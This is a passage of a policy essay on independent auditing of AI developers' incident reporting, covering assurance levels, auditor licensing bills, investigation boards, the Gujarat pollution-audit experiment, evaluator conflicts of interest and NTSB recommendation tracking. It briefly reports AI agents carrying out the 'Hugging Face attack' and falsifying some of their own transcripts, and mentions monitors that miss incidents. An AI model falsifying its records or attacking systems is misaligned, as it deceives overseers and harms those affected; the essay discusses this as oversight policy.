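Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more trust in private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. They argue that governments should not have to supply all the expertise, staff and agility that such audits need. Their main device is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tells readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

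- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples.
- **AAL-2** needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the risks of the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
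- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

An auditor at the lower levels of the scale can find missing incidents but can't rule out that a determined company has hidden some. Legal powers could partly make up for this. Concealment is much riskier if employees must answer questions under oath and destroying a log is a crime.

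Brundage and colleagues also insist that auditors examine the whole company. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor approves the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so an audit limited to incidents involving public products would have missed most of them. For the same reason, they want auditors to see how a company uses its computing hardware, where an unexplained gap might point to training runs or tests missing from the auditor's records.

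One proposal for keeping audit standards up is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and appoints its members. The AI version would have similar government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

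This is an attractive compromise between public authority and private skill, but some of its proponents could benefit from it. The paper's many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would all be natural candidates for the work, though the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

### Should auditors need a licence?

The two main federal proposals of 2026 rely on private evaluators but differ in how those evaluators would be supervised. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee "independent verification organisations", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire one of these organisations and let it see their unredacted records at any time.

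Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to hold a licence. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall but criticised it for not requiring evaluators to be licensed. He described licensing as "the bare minimum" in comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic might choose a demanding evaluator anyway, but its rivals would not have to.

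Registration without a licence does have some advantages. It is quick, which matters when few people are qualified, and a new nonprofit would not have to spend a year satisfying officials. It also gives the government fewer ways to punish an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic has not really defended omitting a licence on these grounds. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company was drawing up requirements for evaluators and still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". Cimino also said that states should keep a role in setting these standards.

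Bullock has the better argument, although a licence alone would achieve little. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had the licences it needed. After Enron collapsed, Congress added regular inspections of audit firms, and an AI licence would need something similar.

Access matters at least as much as licensing. Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on access because it keeps evaluators in place continuously and has stronger rules on what they may see. An unlicensed evaluator with every transcript could find more unreported incidents than a licensed one who sees only a selection. But a developer that can choose among unlicensed evaluators has a reason to avoid the one most likely to use that access. thezvi points out that the evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

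The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on auditing and incident reporting. This clause is aimed at laws such as those in California and Illinois. If Congress passed the Act and federal officials then licensed lax auditors, a state could not simply require stricter ones.

### The risk of political control

Developers have reasons to fear a powerful federal overseer. According to CNA's report on the draft bill, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Some critics of the draft think such experiences explain why it gives officials so little power to block models. Even Bullock, who considers the draft too weak, accepts that rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse.

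An official could abuse an audit mandate too, by auditing only companies that had offended the White House or by leaking what the auditors found. A favoured company might receive no serious audit. A fixed schedule that covers every large developer would make selective auditing harder, because officials would have less choice about whom to audit and when.

An auditor of incident reports needs access to records, staff and permission to publish, but not the power to shut down a model. If legislators gave that power to a different body, they could restrict it without weakening the audits. A politicised auditor that could demand documents would still be dangerous, but less so than one that could also shut down a model.

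Current interventions have a weak legal basis, which is another reason to write the rules down. In a commentary on the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, LawAI criticises a federal action against a developer that relied on improvised and possibly unlawful authority and gave the company no due process. Without a proper procedure, a government may still act in an emergency, but less predictably.

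Independent boards offer some protection against political pressure. The NTSB has five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. But in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. In the same month the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the provision did not pass the Senate. An AI incident auditor modelled on these institutions would probably face similar pressure.

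### An investigation board for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. When CSET proposed the agency, the United States had no significant legislative initiative on AI incident reporting. The agency would work alongside a system that collects mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public. CSET had found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. An auditor could also check a developer's register against the reports from the public.

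The incidents of 2026 gave the idea new support. In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI called in the Guardian for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want it to have its own experts and to bring in outside ones such as METR. To protect developers, they would allow an investigation only when a clear trigger is met, limit it to that incident, legally protect some confidential information, and put one agency in charge. Having a single agency would help companies that face overlapping requests from dozens of attorneys general and several members of Congress.

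Fox-Sowell reports in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* that the Aspen Institute has proposed a similar process for states. GovAI wants regulators to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them and that the rest of the industry had learned from them. GovAI also recommends trying "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.

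These proposals address a gap, because everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack closely did so with OpenAI's consent. But an investigation board on its own could not reliably check whether developers' reporting is complete if it can act only on a clear trigger and must stay within one incident. These limits make the board acceptable to developers, but it would never hear of most unreported incidents and would not be allowed to look for more when it found one.

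Speed is another difficulty. The NTSB often publishes basic facts within weeks, but its final report on the causes of an accident can take two years or more, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. An AI developer could have replaced the model involved several times by then. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack six weeks after Hugging Face announced it, but they examined a much narrower set of questions than an NTSB inquiry would.

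### One body or two?

There is a good practical case for letting one body both audit incident reporting and investigate incidents. An investigator learns where a developer keeps its logs, what its monitors miss and how its staff describe problems, all of which would help an auditor. For example, METR and Redwood learned that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts, which any later auditor of OpenAI would want to know before relying on those transcripts. Audits would also help investigations, since an auditor may find serious unreported events that need investigating.

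A body that both audits incident reporting and investigates reporting failures may have to judge its own work. Suppose an auditor approves a developer's reporting in March, and in September outsiders discover hundreds of unreported agent posts dating from January. Anyone investigating why they went unreported must also ask why the auditor missed them. An investigator from the auditor's own organisation would have an awkward choice between criticising colleagues and blaming the developer for hiding the evidence.

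California's law on AI auditors, AB 1405, forbids them to evaluate their own prior work, according to Mondaq. Air safety has a similar separation. The FAA regulates aviation and the NTSB investigates accidents, partly because the regulator's own failures may have contributed to a crash, according to the policy site PolicyRisk. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation entirely in 1975.

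Investigating incidents and auditing incident reporting also require different things from employees. Investigators want an engineer to explain freely what went wrong, and US law helps the NTSB by barring its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. An auditor may have to show that the same engineer failed to log an incident, which could lead to a fine. A cautious engineer will therefore say less to an interviewer who does both jobs.

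For serious incidents, the investigator should be a separate body from the auditor, with access to the auditor's files and authority to criticise the audit. The auditor should see the investigator's findings, but not everything employees said in confidence. Complete separation would be expensive while there are so few experts, so for smaller incidents it would probably be enough that nobody investigates a company's incidents from a period that they or their employer audited.

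### Dividing the mandate

A single body does not have to supply both the legal powers and the technical skill. Under a divided mandate, the state holds the powers and appoints private experts to do the work. It might operate like this:

1. A state body writes the reporting criteria and tells developers which records to keep.
2. It licenses auditors and assigns one to each developer.
3. The auditor samples the closed cases, searches the raw logs and interviews staff. If the developer refuses access, the state body uses its legal powers.
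4. The auditor gives the developer and the state body the same unredacted report.
5. The state body decides on penalties and refers serious unreported incidents to separate investigators.

California's expert panel recommended much of this in November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel wants the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards. The state would license auditors, could revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors itself. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that auditors would have full access to people and information, the state would see their findings unredacted, and developers would have to prove their compliance. That burden of proof would help in an audit of completeness, because developers could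 no longer benefit from missing logs.

Assigning auditors would ease the pressure that Saurous described, since a developer could not drop one for being too thorough. The private auditor would also provide some protection against political interference, because an official who wanted to suppress or exaggerate a finding would have to overrule an outside expert who had already put it in writing.

Stein and colleagues rate publicly appointed auditors as potentially very independent but warn that tendering is inflexible and that access may depend on security clearances. They suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts under standing agreements so an agency can call on them quickly. The state body also needs enough technical staff of its own to recognise a poor audit. Otherwise it will approve whatever the auditor sends, and each can blame the other when an incident comes to light.

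US constitutional law may also limit access "at any time". Bullock thinks the access rules in Anthropic's draft have problems with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before complying. Closely regulated industries have less protection, but it is uncertain whether AI would count as one. The law would be safer from constitutional challenge if developers could quickly contest a demand before a judge. They should have to preserve the records until the judge rules.

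### Finding enough auditors

All of these plans need more qualified people than currently exist. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says there aren't yet enough independent evaluators to audit every leading developer in depth, and that California's agencies would need money and new staff to supervise them.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body directly involved in auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They scaled this figure to an American industry with revenue of $25 billion in 2024, so it may now be too low. But revenue is a poor guide to the workload, as they acknowledge, because a developer that doubles its sales does not necessarily have twice as many incidents.

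They also think that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If six developers each needed a team of that size all year, the teams alone would employ 72 people. For comparison, Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people for four months. AI models can do much of the reading, but people still have to check the models' conclusions.

Frequent audits would stretch the supply of auditors further. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Six developers would need 18 evaluations a year. Companies will hire incompetent auditors if a law requires more audits than competent ones can perform.

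Starting audits with the largest developers would help. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier only for companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller companies could begin with simpler checks of their incident registers while auditors gain experience.

Legislators have some time to prepare, though perhaps not much. A law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, the month Illinois's audits begin. California could move faster by passing an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds majority in both houses, or by holding a special session, after which a law takes effect in about three months.

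## What keeps an auditor independent of the company it audits?

An auditor with a licence and a legal right to see every transcript may still write a soft report if its income, or its staff's careers, depend on the company. "Independent" is too vague a word to test. But outsiders can answer six narrower questions from contracts, accounts and staff lists:

- Who appoints the auditor?
- Who pays it, and can the fee change with the findings?
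- Who can dismiss it, or decline to hire it again?
- What other business does it have with the company?
- Where did its staff work before, and where do they go next?
- Who controls its access to records, employees and models?

A single form of dependence on the company can compromise an auditor's independence. METR took no fee for its review of the Hugging Face attack, but it admitted that concern about future access had affected its judgement calls on the report.

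### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these questions comes from factories. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water emissions, and sent the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this system.

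Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a different kind of audit:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
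3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the re-checks found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements, since the usual fee was less than the cost of taking them.

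The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors signing up therefore cannot explain the drop.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 0.5% of readings reduces it to 0.14, and capping the highest 1% reduces it to 0.11.

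Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and without re-checks a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor.

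### What carries over to AI incidents

The same firm gave different answers depending on who had hired it. This is a good reason to start reforming AI auditing with how auditors are appointed and paid, and to expect less from codes of ethics. Low fees were a warning sign in Gujarat, and they would be one in AI auditing too. METR's review of a single incident used about $400,000 of computing, so a firm that offers to audit a large developer's whole year for $100,000 is unlikely to search many transcripts.

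The re-checks are much harder to copy in AI auditing. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, but nobody can repeat the AI use of July 2026 to count the incidents. An overseer of AI auditors therefore has no true count to compare with theirs. A second team could search the same sample of transcripts, or judge the same closed cases, without seeing the first team's answers. Any disagreement would mean that at least one team had made a mistake, though the teams may also agree because both missed the same incidents.

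An overseer could test an auditor by having a few invented incidents planted in a developer's logs and counting how many the auditor finds. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on a similar idea, in which whoever hires an inspector changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. The overseer could also base a bonus on the number of planted incidents found. A bonus for every unreported incident would tempt an auditor to inflate trivial events, but the overseer would at least have already judged the planted ones serious.

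In Gujarat, honest auditors improved the reports that reached the regulator, but the new system did not make plants more likely to submit an audit report, which is discouraging for anyone who wants complete reporting. About 70% of the plants in the system submitted one each year, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

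The plants also risked more from an honest report than AI developers do. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 were not legally reportable, so an auditor who found a hundred unreported ones might trigger no penalty. Bad publicity could partly make up for this if the auditor is free to publish.

Random assignment would also be weaker for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where researchers had dozens of audit firms to draw from. Only a handful of organisations could audit a frontier developer, so the developer could stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment would still prevent it from picking the most lenient auditor.

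### Enron and the auditor's other business

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The consulting income can't be the whole explanation, because the audit fee alone was a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

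After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred accounting firms from selling other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the listed companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. But the audited company still pays the auditor, and a new auditor still knows when its predecessor lost the contract for being difficult.

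Another accounting rule covers the dismissal of auditors. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce the change publicly and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could adopt this rule immediately at almost no cost.

### The September letter and Accenture

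On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want every frontier developer to let evaluators work inside the company. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they set three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence:

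- No frontier developer owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

These conditions are sensible but leave a large gap. A developer could choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee and decline to hire it again after a harsh report, without breaching any of them. The signatories partly address this elsewhere in the letter by asking for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after unflattering conclusions, but they don't ask for anyone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. Some of them lead evaluation nonprofits, which would gain work if the condition on other business excluded consulting firms.

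Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

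Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners and have run a joint business group under a deal announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. TechInformed reported at the time that the group would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Anthropic's coding tool. This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the signatories wanted to rule out. If Faculty found that Anthropic had been hiding incidents, Faculty's parent company, Accenture, would have a harder time selling Claude to clients.

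Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge might help with some evaluations, but it is little use for the many incidents disclosed in 2026 that happened while developers were training or testing models. Anthropic says it will fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Urgency is a fair reason to pay the first evaluator directly, but it does not explain choosing one with a joint sales operation. Neither company's press release addressed the conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions.

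A large firm could survive losing a client far more easily than a small evaluator could. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's entire $1 billion in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty's managers may worry more about losing the contract, since it is likely to matter much more to them than to Accenture, the parent company.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture isn't exclusive. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. More evaluators would help if they examined the same questions, because a lenient one would risk being contradicted by another. That check would be missing if one tested safeguards and another reviewed incidents.

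### METR's money, access and friends

METR, by contrast, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It relies mainly on donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Infobae lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into reducing risks from AI.

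METR does accept free use of developers' models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it says that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

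Critics think evaluators' ties to AI companies compromise their independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the whole field, arguing that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the inspectors.

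The comparison is effective, but it shows only that influence is possible. Infobae reports that there is no evidence that METR acted on Anthropic's instructions. Its need for access is a better-documented influence, which even $71 million in donations cannot remove.

Developers can also restrict access by limiting evaluators' time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

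Bak-Coleman also argues that an evaluator has to look independent as well as be independent, and METR's own conflict-of-interest policy supports this view. Under the policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who saw the full details of its staff's conflicts would have "materially less trust" in an assessment. This is a good test, but METR applies it to itself, and a regulator or an overseer of auditors would be a more convincing judge.

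### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review.

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. In a letter to several of OpenAI's safety bodies, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material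 before he shared it. They believe OpenAI used the matter as a pretext.

OpenAI denies this. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

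Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not made public which rule it believes Korbak broke or what he shared. Even if talking to METR was his job, he could have broken a rule while doing it. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That was the researchers' worst prediction, and it has not come true so far. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

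The effect on other employees may last longer. According to CNBC, Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. This is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear is easy to believe. An engineer who knows about an unlogged incident must now guess how much they can safely tell an auditor. The September letter's section on retaliation would protect evaluators, but it does not mention the employees who talk to them.

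A written list of what staff may share with an auditor would remove much of the guesswork. The developer could also agree to show its evidence to an outside overseer if it dismisses someone who recently served as an auditor's contact. This would slow its response to a real leak, so it could suspend the person's access immediately and let the overseer review the dismissal afterwards.

### Pooled and public funding

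Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. The proposal resembles Gujarat's central pool, and it would remove a developer's power to reward a lenient auditor or deny income to a strict one.

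The main drawback is that whoever runs the fund would have power over which auditors prosper, so developers would have good reason to try to control it. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit in charge, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. But they also suggest that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If contributions are voluntary, a company could also stop paying after a bad report.

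The sums may also be too small. At the daily cost of OpenAI's review of its own records, $50 million would last about 100 days, so the fund could pay auditors only to check samples from such a review.

Public funding would be harder for a developer to withdraw. Legislators could pay for audits from general taxation, or charge developers a compulsory fee. But officials who disliked an auditor's findings could cut its budget. A fee fixed by law for several years at a time would offer some protection.

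### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation makes a company change its auditor after a set number of years. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it because long partnerships can make assessors dependent on the companies they assess. Gujarat already barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but false readings were common anyway. An auditor who must leave after three years still wants other plants to hire it, and a reputation for strictness would not help it get that work.

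The main drawback of rotating auditors is lost knowledge. An auditor may need months to learn where a developer keeps its logs and what its monitors miss, and a replacement would have to learn this again. Qualified evaluators are so few that a developer might also run out of replacements. After Enron, former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of accounting firms, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not adopt it. Sarbanes-Oxley instead requires the lead partner on each audit to change every five years but lets the firm stay. That compromise would suit AI better, at least until there are more evaluators.

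Cooling-off periods restrict moves between auditors and the companies they audit. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. An AI version could stop evaluators from joining a developer for a year after auditing it, and stop former employees from auditing their old employer for a similar period. Shares also need a rule because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their equity immediately, so a newly hired assessor might profit from the success of the company under review.

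A strict ban on moving between AI developers and their auditors could exclude many of the people who know how a developer's systems work, and deter others who might want a job at one later. The labour market is already very small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, says the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A shorter ban for junior staff and a longer one for whoever signs the report would exclude and deter fewer people.

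### Published conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and several evaluators already practise it under the AEF-1 standard. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard. Its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs at the company, past consulting or pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company under review, whose father invested in it and funds the evaluator, and who receives a job offer from the company halfway through the evaluation.

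A few more questions would easily close most of these gaps. A job offer, however, needs more than disclosure. Anyone who receives one during an audit should stop working on the audit unless they decline the offer immediately.

The main drawback of disclosure is the loss of privacy, because a full statement may reveal who is married to whom or who has invested in what. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reader who learns that three members of an audit team have friends at the company cannot tell how far to discount the report unless the statement also explains what those three people did in the audit. Under METR's policy, staff already write down such details and imagine how an outsider would react if METR published them. Publishing them, with names removed where necessary, would be more useful.

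## How do existing oversight bodies publish cases and obtain responses?

A developer could change nothing after an independent auditor reports that it missed a hundred incidents. Oversight bodies in other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. Most publish case summaries, which are short accounts of single cases. Several also ask for an organisational response, a formal reply in which the organisation explains what it will do and by when, or why it will do nothing. The six bodies below differ in whom they name, what they can demand, and whether anyone checks that the promised changes were made.

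### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB publishes a report on each major transport accident it investigates, with the facts, its analysis and the probable cause. It names the companies involved but usually refers to pilots and drivers by their jobs. Many reports end with safety recommendations, each addressed to the organisation best able to act. The board has issued more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Status Explanation*.

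The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the board tells recipients that it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." It asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 for an urgent recommendation, with specific actions and a timeline. A private company can ignore this request, but the law requires the Department of Transportation to answer, though not to agree. *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from PHMSA, the department's agency for pipelines and hazardous materials, describes this requirement.

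The board judges each reply and gives the recommendation a public status label. These are the most useful ones:

- **Open – Await Response:** the recipient has not yet sent a usable reply.
- **Open – Acceptable Response:** the recipient plans an action that would comply once it is finished.
- **Open – Unacceptable Response:** the recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the board wants it to reconsider.
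- **Closed – Acceptable Action:** the recipient has finished the action, and it complies.
- **Closed – Unacceptable Action:** the recipient disagrees and the board sees no point in further argument, or the recipient has run out of time.
- **Closed – Reconsidered:** the recipient has convinced the board that the recommendation would not work, would cause other problems or was unnecessary.

A recipient with an open recommendation should update the NTSB at least once a year. These updates distinguish promised actions from completed ones, which many companies' public statements do not. However, the NTSB's "Acceptable Action" label relies on the recipient's own response and supporting documents, so it does not mean that an inspector has looked at the aircraft.

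A recommendation can also be closed without being carried out. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its list of priorities. In six cases, the recipient had done what the board wanted, or something equivalent or better. In the seventh, the recipient had failed to act acceptably. The board replaced the eighth with a new recommendation, which was still open. Counting all eight as fixed would overstate progress by a third.

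By the end of 2006, the board had issued more than 12,100 recommendations and recipients had implemented 82% of them, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007), an aviation news report. Another 989, about 8%, were still open, so the board had closed roughly 10% without getting what it asked for. These figures are old, and they don't measure how much difference each change made. A board could also raise its implementation rate by recommending only what recipients were already willing to do.

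Difficult recommendations can stay open for decades. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB* reported that of 19 aviation recommendations still open on the board's 2021–2022 priority list, seven had drawn an unacceptable response, ten an acceptable one and two no response. The extreme case began in 1969, when a fatal rail collision in Darien, Connecticut, led the NTSB to start calling for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. A law that Congress passed in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, finally got railways to install the systems, and they finished doing so on the required lines at the end of 2020.

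### Boeing as a party to an investigation

The NTSB relies on manufacturers for technical knowledge, so it makes them "parties" to its investigations. A party's engineers help gather and interpret evidence, but only the board decides the probable cause and issues recommendations.

Boeing became a party to the NTSB's investigation in January 2024, two days after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 near Portland, Oregon. It signed an agreement not to release information from the investigation without the NTSB's approval. In June, a Boeing executive discussed the evidence and possible causes at a media briefing. The NTSB announced sanctions two days later in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party but lost access to the investigation's information, according to FLYING's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Sharing Door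 Plug Blow Out Investigative Details*. The NTSB warned that Boeing could also lose its party status for further breaches, according to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024).

In an NTSB investigation, the board decides what the manufacturer may publish. The NTSB (2024) reminded Boeing by letter that this restriction also covers off-the-record conversations with reporters. The board can be strict because it can subpoena the evidence from Boeing. In the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI decided which non-public information the reviewers could publish.

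### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

If a coroner investigating a death in England or Wales finds a risk that could kill someone else, and believes that somebody should act, the coroner must by law send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to whoever has the power to do so. The report describes the death, sets out the coroner's concerns, and names the person who died, the coroner and the recipients. The Chief Coroner may redact parts before publication.

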